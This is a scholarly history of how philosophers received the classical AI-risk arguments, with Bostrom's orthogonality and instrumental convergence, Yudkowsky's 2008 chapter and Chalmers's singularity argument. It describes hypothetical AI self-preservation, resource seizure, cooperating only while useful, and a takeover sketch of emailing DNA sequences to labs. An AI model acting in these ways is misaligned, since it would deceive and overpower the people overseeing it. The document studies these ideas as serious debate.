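# How academic philosophy received the classical arguments for AI risk, 2008–2015

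## The claims at issue and what counts as academic standing

The classical arguments for AI risk are a few related arguments that machines far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, even if their makers mean no harm. They depend mainly on what intelligence and goals are, and little on the details of any particular system, so philosophers can judge them, but for a long time few did. The arguments developed on mailing lists, on websites and at a private institute, and did not appear in any number in philosophy journals, refereed conferences and university-press books until the period from 2008 to 2015.

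### Four claims

The classical arguments for AI risk depend mainly on four claims. The private institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put all four on one page in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013).

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that is better than people at all intellectual work will also be better at designing machines. For example, if a firm's programmers write a program that programs better than they do, the firm can have it write a better version, which writes a better one still, and after a few rounds the programmers no longer understand their own software. If nothing stops the process, it ends in a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds.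 The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), required a superintelligence to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Many writers call the explosion "the singularity", a looser term that also covers rapid technological change in general.

The orthogonality thesis holds that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's final goals from its intelligence. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, hence the name. Final goals are those an agent has for their own sake, as opposed to instrumental goals, which it has only as a means to something else. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would be very good at this, but its intelligence need not lead it to ask whether the decimals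 are worth having. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how easy they would be to build, as Bostrom says in a footnote.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will often have reason to pursue the same means. MIRI points out that filling a galaxy with happy beings takes matter and energy, and so does filling it with paperclips. Bostrom's list of such means includes self-preservation, protecting one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The pi calculator illustrates most of these, because it will compute no more digits if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, and many more if it gets more computers. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had predicted tendencies of this kind in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives".

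The fragility of value is the claim that leaving out a single human value can, in some cases though not all, lose nearly everything we care about. MIRI compares this to dialling a ten-digit phone number with nine digits right, which does not reach somebody ninety per cent similar to the person the caller wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, gives a grimmer example in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where a mind has nearly every human value but lacks our dislike of repetition, and so spends the rest of time replaying a single perfect experience. MIRI distinguishes fragility from the complexity of value, which is the claim that even an idealised statement of human preferences would be very long. Values could be complex without being fragile if leaving out any one of them did only a little harm.

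All four claims are phrased in terms of wants and goals. Chalmers conceded that this may be "a sort of anthropomorphism" but kept it as a working assumption.

### How the claims combine

Suppose that a laboratory builds a machine that is better than people at building machines, and an intelligence explosion follows. The laboratory now has a superintelligence that it cannot overrule. If orthogonality is true, the machine's intelligence does not guarantee that it will be wise or kind. Even a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi has reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove whatever might interfere, and Bostrom notes that human beings are possible threats and certainly physical resources. Fragility is a worry even if the laboratory tries to give the machine good goals from the start. In MIRI's example, a superintelligence given the goal of making people happy will turn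 their pleasure centres up to the maximum.

The classical arguments do not assume that an AI would be malicious. The Singularity Institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, argued in a paper section headed "Indifference, Not Malice" that human survival takes scarce resources and that an AI may have other uses for them.

Not everyone who made the argument used every part of it. Bostrom's paper relies on just orthogonality and convergence, and its conclusion is therefore modest. It concludes that it is dangerous to rely on a machine's good behaviour when the machine behaves well only because doing so serves its purposes. The pi calculator cooperates with people while cooperation yields more digits, and stops once it expects more digits from destroying them. Chalmers wrote that we should not count on lasting long alongside a powerful system that values scientific progress but does not care either way whether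 people exist. In a chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, the Springer volume edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm stated the argument in two sentences. They argued that an intelligence explosion could make an AI too powerful for people to stop, and that the result could be disastrous if its goals differ from ours.

A reader can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly, with many chances to correct mistakes, may agree that a pi-obsessed superintelligence is possible but think that engineers would catch the fault while the machine was still weak. Someone who thinks morality is a matter of reason may welcome an intelligence explosion. The argument also has a logical gap, because the premise that a superintelligence could have almost any goal implies nothing about which goal it is likely to have. To show that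 a harmful goal is likely, the argument needs the fragility of value and some view about how carefully engineers will work, and philosophy cannot supply that view.

Three older positions in philosophy bear on orthogonality. Humeans about motivation, following David Hume, hold that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If they are right, a machine could believe every moral truth and not be moved to act on any of them. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Realism counts against orthogonality only with the added premise that a sufficiently intelligent mind would both learn these facts and act on them. Ethical rationalists, following Immanuel Kant, hold that reason by itself commits any rational agent to moral principles. Chalmers inferred that if intelligence brings this kind of rationality, an intelligence explosion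 would also bring a "morality explosion".

### Where the claims lived before 2008

The oldest claim is that there could be an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good argued for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he called the machine that would start the explosion "the last invention that man need ever make". He did not write the article as a warning, and its abstract opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", then introduces a theory of how assemblies of brain cells produce thought. Good was an eminent academic, but according to Chalmers his article went largely unappreciated at the time. The idea passed to science fiction writers and futurists. Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983, and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea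 to a wide public in 2005.

The claims about goals developed largely on the web. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and existential risks, to February 2000. That July, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, its first purpose was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Safety soon became a concern, and Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length web document on how to design an AI with benevolent goals. Chalmers later referred readers to it for a treatment of how to constrain a machine's values that was far more extensive than his own.

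The arguments' university base was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded in 2005 in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in the early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director. They felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to pay the bills. Much of the early work was on the ethics of human enhancement. Members talked about the risk from AI for years, but it became a major focus only around 2010. FHI did host part of the argument early on, in Overcoming Bias, a group blog it started in November 2006. Yudkowsky laid the ground for *Value is Fragile* there, and he estimated that a full defence of it would run through three quarters of his posts on the blog.

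Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the subject had not been of great interest to academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, though one might expect it to be. The discussion had gone on largely outside universities, in internet forums, popular media and books, and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He noted exceptions, including Bostrom. He suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" was perhaps responsible for the resistance, which he thought a shame. Awret (2012) quoted the passage in the *Introduction* to a special issue of replies to Chalmers and offered no other explanation.

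This is only a guess, and other causes probably contributed. Sandberg observes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. Those preferences would hold back any new subject, speculative or not. Some proponents of the arguments also saw little point in publishing in journals. *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, a forum post from the Singularity Institute's circle of supporters, complains that journal articles take a lot of time and money and that journals are averse to novelty. It adds that pieces on websites seemed to have drawn more attention than their journal counterparts. Some of the arguments' absence from journals may therefore be due to papers that were never submitted.

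### Four parts of academic standing

Asking whether academic philosophy "accepted" the arguments is too blunt, because academic standing has at least four parts, none of which measures whether a claim is true. The first is peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a work to specialists, usually anonymous, who can demand changes or advise against publication. The second is whether specialists argue about the work once it is out. Arguments against it count as much as arguments for it, since people seldom bother to refute work they think beneath notice. The third is whether universities employ people to work on the subject, in individual posts or in institutes. The fourth is whether the subject appears in the textbooks, handbooks and encyclopedias from which students learn a field's questions.

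A work can have any one of these without the others. Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees in *The Superintelligent Will*, so the paper was reviewed, but a reviewed paper can still go unread. Good's article appeared in an academic series, but few people took it up. A book can sell well even if most specialists reject its argument, and the web essays found readers without being refereed.

Specialists' responses to an argument are not all equally strong evidence of its academic standing. Chalmers's paper drew more than twenty commentaries, a large number for a philosophy article, but the journal had solicited them, which makes them weaker evidence of interest than unsolicited ones. A field can also have academic posts and still be held in contempt. The Future of Humanity Institute lasted nineteen years at Oxford, yet Sandberg remembers that many of its topics once "elicited sneers of derision".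 It closed on 16 April 2024, after the Faculty had declined to renew the remaining contracts. By then, according to its closing notice, leading AI laboratories and government agencies were pursuing the same topics.

The Singularity Institute had no university behind it and had to think about appearances. It changed its name to MIRI in January 2013 because it had sold its annual conference to the similarly named Singularity University and agreed to give up the old name. MIRI (2013) reported that researchers consulted about the new name said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

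The main venues through which the claims entered academic life are these; most of the dates are Sandberg's.

| Date | Venue | What appeared or took place there |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford University Press | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with Yudkowsky's chapter on AI |
| 2010 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* 17(9–10) | Chalmers, *The Singularity* |
| January 2011 | Winter Intelligence Conference, Oxford | FHI's first conference explicitly on AI |
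| 2012 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* 19 | Two special issues of replies to Chalmers |
| May 2012 | *Minds and Machines* 22(2) | Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* |
| 2012 | Springer | *Singularity Hypotheses* |
| December 2012 | AGI-12 and AGI Impacts, Oxford | Back-to-back conferences on general AI and its effects |
| 2013 | *Analysis and Metaphysics* 12 | Stuart Armstrong's defence of orthogonality |
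| September 2013 | Philosophy and Theory of AI, Oxford | Philosophers and computer scientists; keynote by Stuart Russell |
| 2014 | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* 26(3) | Vincent Müller, "Risks of general artificial intelligence" |
| 2014 | Oxford University Press | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Workshop at the AAAI conference on AI | "Corrigibility", by Nate Soares and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Armstrong |

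## The AI chapter in Global Catastrophic Risks (2008)

The earliest of the venues listed above was *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), an anthology of 22 chapters on what could go badly wrong for humanity as a whole. Oxford University Press published it in July 2008.

The editors used "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for anything that might seriously damage human well-being across the world. They considered an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage too small to count, but they included an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion. They deliberately left the cases in between vague. They called the worst of these risks existential, meaning that they threaten to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.

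The book groups its hazards into those from nature, such as asteroids and super-volcanoes, those from unintended consequences, and those from hostile acts, such as nuclear war and terrorism. AI is among the unintended consequences, along with climate change, pandemics and particle accelerator accidents. This fits the argument for AI risk, which does not assume that anyone intends harm. In their introduction, the editors wrote that AI was not an imminent risk, nor "as uncontroversially a serious cause for concern" as pandemics, but that in the long run it was arguably the main challenge humanity faces. Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, asked in his foreword only that readers keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction.

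### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters. One surveys the cognitive biases that distort people's judgement of large risks, and he asks readers to read it before the other, "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk". Much of the AI chapter is also about mistakes in thinking. He says at the start that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

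Yudkowsky first examines the mistake of anthropomorphism, or expecting human traits in nonhuman things, and gives an evolutionary explanation for it. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one, only one individual in 1,024 will have the full set. Evolution can therefore build complex machinery only from parts that nearly everyone already has, so human minds are very alike. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human. Imagining yourself in someone's position is a good way to predict what a human will do, and we use the same method on minds that are nothing like ours.

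Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky thinks the artist probably never asked why a giant insect would want her. The artist found the woman attractive, took this for a fact about her, and so gave the monster the same taste. Yudkowsky also cites an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Subjects who said they believed that God can be everywhere and attend to many things at once still retold stories about God as if he were in one place doing one thing at a time. Other subjects, who heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer, made the same kind of mistake to a lesser degree.

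Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds, rather than use themselves as a guide to what an AI might be like. Humanity is a tiny circle in one corner of this map, and the word "AI" covers nearly all the rest. Two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, so he thinks it is pointless to ask what AIs in general will want.

This is the closest Yudkowsky's chapter comes to arguing for orthogonality, but it supports only the weaker claim that we have good reason not to infer an AI's goals from our own. It does not show that intelligence and goals vary independently, since very different minds might still reach the same conclusions, as an abacus and a pocket calculator give the same answer to seven times eight. Kantians think morality is like arithmetic in this respect.

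For the rest of his argument, Yudkowsky relies on a definition. He replaces "intelligence" with "optimisation process", meaning a system that hits small targets in large search spaces. Hardly any arrangements of a Toyota Corolla's atoms make a working car, so whatever produced the Corolla must have been a powerful optimiser. He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. The definition requires no consciousness, emotion or malice, and even natural selection satisfies it. It also settles in advance what a Kantian would want to discuss, because if intelligence is only skill at hitting targets, it can obviously come with any target. Yudkowsky therefore mostly assumes orthogonality, though he admits that separating a mind's capability from its motive is itself a somewhat anthropomorphic, if useful,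 way to look at it.

Yudkowsky warns against inferring what an AI will do from what it could do, which he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. In his example, someone argues that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This ignores whether the superintelligence would want to bake them. Yudkowsky notes that pessimists commit the same fallacy when they argue that an AI would wipe out humanity because it could.

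### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" for AI designed to have good motives, and he describes two ways its makers could fail. In a philosophical failure, they build the wrong thing. He imagines programmers who sincerely believe in communism and build an AI to bring it about. The first communists, he says, were usually idealists who expected people to work less and live better, and they were wrong about the facts. An AI whose fixed goal was communism would keep pursuing it even after learning that it made people miserable. Its programmers should have made people's happiness the goal, instead of a means they believed would achieve it.

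In a technical failure, the goal is fine but the code does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky criticises a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to teach simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then make that happiness the goal of more powerful machines. He illustrates the problem with a story, which he says may be apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network for the US Army to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network performed perfectly, even on photographs it had never seen, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

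A network trained on smiling faces might likewise accept a tiny drawing of a smile. Nobody would notice the error while the AI was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a superintelligence could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Even if the AI understood that its makers had meant something else, that would help only if they had also made it care about what they meant. Hibbard objected that the comparison with the tanks does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, and that in his design people's expressions of agreement would keep training the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky reported the objection in a footnote and answered it on the web. The chapter also contains a partial answer, which is that an AI built to satisfy its programmers might rewrite their brains so that they were satisfied.

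These examples are the chapter's case for the fragility of value. Each shows how a goal that sounds sensible could have a worthless result if something very powerful pursued it. They make the claim plausible but don't establish it, because a reader who thinks that most small errors in a goal would do only a little harm can accept them all as exceptions.

### The speed of self-improvement

Yudkowsky's longest argument is for the intelligence explosion. He says an AI that rewrote its own code could change its own basic workings, which neither evolution nor human learning has ever done. He uses the history of nuclear physics to answer people who doubt that an explosion could happen because AI research has been so slow.

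Yudkowsky suggests that an AI's self-improvement could work like a nuclear chain reaction, in which a gradual change can have a sudden effect once it crosses a threshold. His example is the pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Whether a reaction in such a pile grows depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below one, every chain of fissions dies out. The team added layers slowly and steadily, and Fermi calculated that k would reach one between the 56th and 57th. With 57 layers, k was 1.0006. The neutrons went through about 1,200 generations in two minutes, so the reaction doubled in that time, whereas with k at 0.9994 it would have faded away. For self-improvement, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

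Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's nuclear pile answers the sceptic's objection that AI research moves slowly, because it shows that slow research can lead to a sudden event. It doesn't show that AI will behave like uranium. Fermi could calculate k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, but nobody knew the equivalent value for a self-improving program, or whether it would stay above one after the program had made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky says he has no precise calculation, but he thinks sharp jumps are likely. He also points out that our ancestors went from caves to skyscrapers very quickly by evolutionary standards, without any increase in the pressure of natural selection.

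Yudkowsky's other reason to plan for an intelligence explosion is caution. An AI that stays Friendly through a sudden jump in intelligence should also stay Friendly if progress is slow, just as a bridge built for trucks will carry cars. This reason applies even to someone who does not expect an explosion.

### What a hostile AI would do, and why to start early

Yudkowsky sketches one way a fast-thinking AI could get power over the physical world. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the contents of the vials. The result is a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. He imagines this might take a week. Such an AI would neither hate people nor love them, he says, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

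The sentence briefly expresses the instrumental convergence thesis, but he assumes without argument that an AI would want rapid control over matter, whatever its final goal. He gives no general argument like the one about drives that Omohundro published the same year. He does argue for one convergent means, protecting one's own goals. People often told him that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite itself to remove any constraint. He replied that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. An AI with good goals would have the same reason to keep them. It might still change them by mistake, so he suggests borrowing a method from chip designers, who verify chips with 155 million transistors using proofs that humans guide and machines check. An AI might check changes to its own code in a similar way.

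Yudkowsky argued for starting work early because AI might advance in a sudden jump. If the first AI past some threshold could stop all later ones, somebody would have to get Friendliness right only once, but on the first attempt and before anyone less careful succeeded. He expected the necessary mathematics to take years to develop, and noted that past technological revolutions had given little warning. He also worried that the most powerful methods of the time were unsuitable, because nobody could tell how a neural network reached its decisions. Researchers might perfect techniques that could produce AI but not Friendly AI, and then have to redo thirty years of work.

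All this depends on the first powerful AI gaining a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and describes milder possibilities, in which no single AI can do catastrophic damage and it would be enough for most AIs to be Friendly.

### What the anthology gave the argument

The AI chapter appeared alongside chapters by eminent people in other fields. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote the next chapter, on accelerator disasters, and included autonomous robots in a short list of technologies that might run out of control. Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, wrote on public policy. The Oxford Martin School, in its notice of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), listed general AI together with nuclear war, terrorism and biological weapons. Through the book, policy analysts who would never have read a mailing list about superintelligence could come across the argument while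 looking up other risks, such as pandemics.

The book's biographical notes describe Yudkowsky as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute, while most of the other contributors held academic positions. Two members of the private Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote the chapter on nanotechnology. The editors therefore relied on people without academic jobs for the two most speculative technologies in the book.

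The book also contains no reply from a philosopher. The nearest thing to criticism is a chapter by the sociologist James Hughes on beliefs about the end of the world. He compares some predictions of the Singularity with the Christian Rapture, in which the elect ascend and everyone else stays behind. His examples are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, not Yudkowsky. He says he is examining how such hopes and fears distort people's assessment of risk, not judging the evidence for the predictions.

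The chapter's inclusion in an Oxford University Press book is also weaker evidence of academic acceptance than it appears. Bostrom, who helped choose the contents, had been writing about superintelligence since 1998. The editors thank one scholar, Cosma Shalizi, for reading a draft of the whole book closely and critically, but they do not describe any refereeing of individual chapters. The Future of Humanity Institute, on its page for the book, quoted *Nature*'s description of it as "a mine of peer-reviewed information".

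### Reviews and early citations

Seth Baum's *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, written for the journal *Risk Analysis*, is warm about the book but gives the AI chapter only one sentence. Baum, then in the geography department at Pennsylvania State University, wrote that AI is very difficult to assess but might eventually destroy us or, if it is Friendly, protect us from all the other catastrophes. He was "particularly glad" that the editors had included "exotic" risks without strong institutional research support, naming AI and nanotechnology, and he warned that we may ignore them at our peril. He also found some chapters clearly more authoritative than others, without saying which. The review shows that a risk scholar thought AI belonged in the field, but Baum did not say in it whether he thought Yudkowsky's argument works.

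In *Book review* (2008), the blogger behind the Bayesian Investor Blog called the AI chapter probably the most important in the book, since few people trying to build AI seemed to understand the possibilities it describes. The reviewer found its claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible, but thought the argument needed only an important first-mover advantage, which depends only weakly on speed. This is a fair reading of the case for starting early, but it gives less support to the scenario of a week-long takeover.

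Scholars could read the chapter without buying the book, because Yudkowsky (2007) put a draft on his website under a licence that let anyone copy it unaltered. In the August 2006 version, he wrote that he cited no major works on the global risks of AI because, as far as he could tell, there were none. The printed chapter omits this remark. In a late footnote, Yudkowsky welcomes a computing journal's special issue on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave acceptably, but notes that it deals mainly with near-term systems.

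Some of the most prominent early citations came from philosophy. Chalmers cited the chapter in 2010 in connection with provably friendly AI, and Bostrom quoted it in *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012. Bostrom had edited the book, so Chalmers's citation is better evidence that the argument had spread. In computing, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited the chapter in 2010 in the third edition of their standard AI textbook. Yudkowsky had described the previous edition in a footnote as a rare exception to the field's neglect of the subject, because it discussed the risks of AI and called for more research.

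## The intelligence explosion: Chalmers's argument and its 26 commentaries

Yudkowsky had defended the intelligence explosion by comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction. Two years later Chalmers turned the idea into a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He was known for his work on consciousness, but he had been interested in the idea since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He did not claim to be original, and mainly wanted to make the existing discussion more rigorous and bring it to academic philosophers and scientists.

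### The premises and their qualifications

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. His argument, slightly reworded, is this:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

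He calls the three premises equivalence, extension and amplification, and he adds the words "absent defeaters" to every line.

Chalmers deliberately kept the time qualifiers loose. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" covers the two combined. Enthusiasts had been much bolder, with Good predicting an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky, in a 1996 essay he later disowned, predicting a singularity by 2021. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on ever faster hardware because he thought the hard part was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

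Sixteen of those thirty years have passed, and AI already speeds up AI development. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the speed-up (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

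A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or machine, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It could be a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a government ban, or an AI+ that sees no advantage in building its own successor. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not ban the research, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

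The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thought this qualification ruined the argument. In a critique on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he complained that without an analysis of the defeaters, the argument amounts only to the claim that something is true unless something proves it false. He was responding to a talk. The article does better, because Chalmers sorts defeaters into kinds and does not count everything that could prevent an explosion as one. If no mind could be much cleverer than ours, for example, there would be no explosion, but the reason would be a false premise and not a defeater, since nobody would have had the ability to create such a mind in the first place.

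Pigliucci's complaint has some force if the conclusion is read as a forecast. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are active prevention and a lack of motivation, so someone could accept all his premises and still expect that superintelligence will never arrive.

### Why expect human-level AI, and then more

Chalmers's main support for the equivalence premise is the emulation argument. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws, and that people will be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. A system that behaves like an intelligent human is AI, so he concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

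Philosophers had been arguing against human-level AI for decades, and Chalmers avoided most of their objections instead of refuting them again. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose had argued that no algorithm could do what human minds do, and Hubert Dreyfus had argued that the mind does not work by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replied that his argument does not require the artificial system to be a conventional computer. If the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build a system that uses them too.

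John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine could behave just like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by behaviour alone in this argument, because a system whose outputs were superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The argument could still fail if something nonphysical, which no machine can copy, helps to control the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this kind of nonphysical control.

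Chalmers also argued that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In their commentary, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom examined a difficulty with this argument. Intelligence might have evolved in very few places in the universe, by extraordinary luck, and the intelligent beings in those places would still find that it had evolved. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom thought the argument could survive, partly because octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from us. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic but concluded that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role.

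The extension premise depends on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Computer programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible. Human reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not, because, as Chalmers points out, better sex would not produce more intelligent babies.

Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. This is awkward for Chalmers, since emulation is his main reason for expecting human-level AI. He answers that emulated brains could run faster or work in large groups, and so help to find an extendible method. That is plausible, but the step to AI+ would then need a new discovery, not just a routine upgrade.

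### Fixed gains and shrinking gains

The amplification premise is the intelligence explosion proper, and Chalmers supports it by imagining a chain of machines. The chain begins with the first AI+ and its maker, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine must be built by the previous one and exceed it in intelligence by at least δ. Chalmers argues that, absent defeaters, every machine in the chain will build another, so the chain will eventually reach superintelligence.

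A numerical example shows why δ matters. Suppose the makers of the first AI+ score 100 points for intelligence and their machine scores 110, so δ is 10. If every generation gains 10 points, the next machines score 120, 130 and 140, and the scores keep rising without limit. If superintelligence begins at 1,000 points, the ninetieth generation reaches it. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10 to 5 to 2.5. After five generations the score is about 119.4. After n generations the total gain is 20(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which is always less than 20. Each machine is still more intelligent than the last, but none ever reaches 120, so there is no intelligence explosion.

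The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this objection in *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers* (2012), saying that the argument was unsound because a series of exponentially shrinking increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series. In the example, the machine with 115 points is only 5 points above its maker, which is less than δ, so it does not count as the next machine in the chain.

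This reply saves the logic of the argument but does not rule out shrinking gains. McDermott could restate his objection as a doubt about whether a machine with 110 points could build one with 120, and Chalmers accepts that this doubt is legitimate.

Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, over enough generations. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, for example, 49 generations bring a hundredfold increase.

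Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind, but his case against them is short. He suggests that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10 per cent in the next generation. His evidence is that a relatively small difference in ability separates Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance, which is an enormous difference in results. He adds that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence. Even if returns did diminish, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

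Whether gains shrink also depends on how people measure them. The same series of machines could gain 10, 10 and 10 points on one scale and 10, 5 and 2.5 on another. Chalmers responds by allowing only scales that roughly match our ordinary judgements of intelligence. This is reasonable, but those judgements come from comparing people and animals, and may give little guidance about minds far beyond ours.

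Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. *The Singularity, Again*, a blog post about a discussion with Chalmers, mentions one participant's suggestion that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that will not explode. Chalmers already had a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It needs only an ability that amplifies itself, and he suggests programming. Suppose that people have a programming ability of 1 and can build a machine with an ability of 1.2. If a programmer who is 20 per cent better can build machines that are 20 per cent better, that machine can build one with an ability of 1.44, which can build one of about 1.73, and so on.

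Chalmers's argument also needs other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, to rise with the self-amplifying one, because an explosion in programming ability alone would matter much less. He calls it a substantive open question whether they would, and finds the connection more plausible for science than for happiness. Anyone who uses the argument to show that AI is dangerous has to answer the same question about the ability to take over the world.

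### The 2012 symposium

At a party at the end of a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson, Awret and Chalmers agreed that Chalmers's talk there would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. They received enough commentaries to fill two issues. In his commentary, *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter called Chalmers's article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal.

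Chalmers counted 26 contributions, whose authors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a neuroscientist, a physicist and a psychiatrist. He estimated that about four articles wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical. He did not classify the remaining article, by the philosopher Richard Brown, which is about consciousness.

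Most of the nine philosophers neither fully endorsed nor fully rejected Chalmers's argument. The four wholehearted endorsements came from three AI researchers and a physicist. Five of the philosophers were sympathetic, Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz were mildly sceptical, and Selmer Bringsjord was wholly sceptical. Only Bostrom, Bringsjord and Prinz wrote chiefly about whether there would be a singularity. Chalmers's article has later parts on how to give machines good values, where he discusses Hume and Kant, and on whether a person could survive as a computer upload. These parts touch on older debates about consciousness and personal identity, which several of the philosophers continued.

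In *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), Dennett read the article as a mystery story whose solution comes only at the end. Chalmers replied that his own views on consciousness play only a marginal role in the article, so Dennett had misread it. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan accepted for the sake of discussion that AI+ would come, and asked what it would be like. He suggested that it might be free of the human habit of dividing the world into subject and object.

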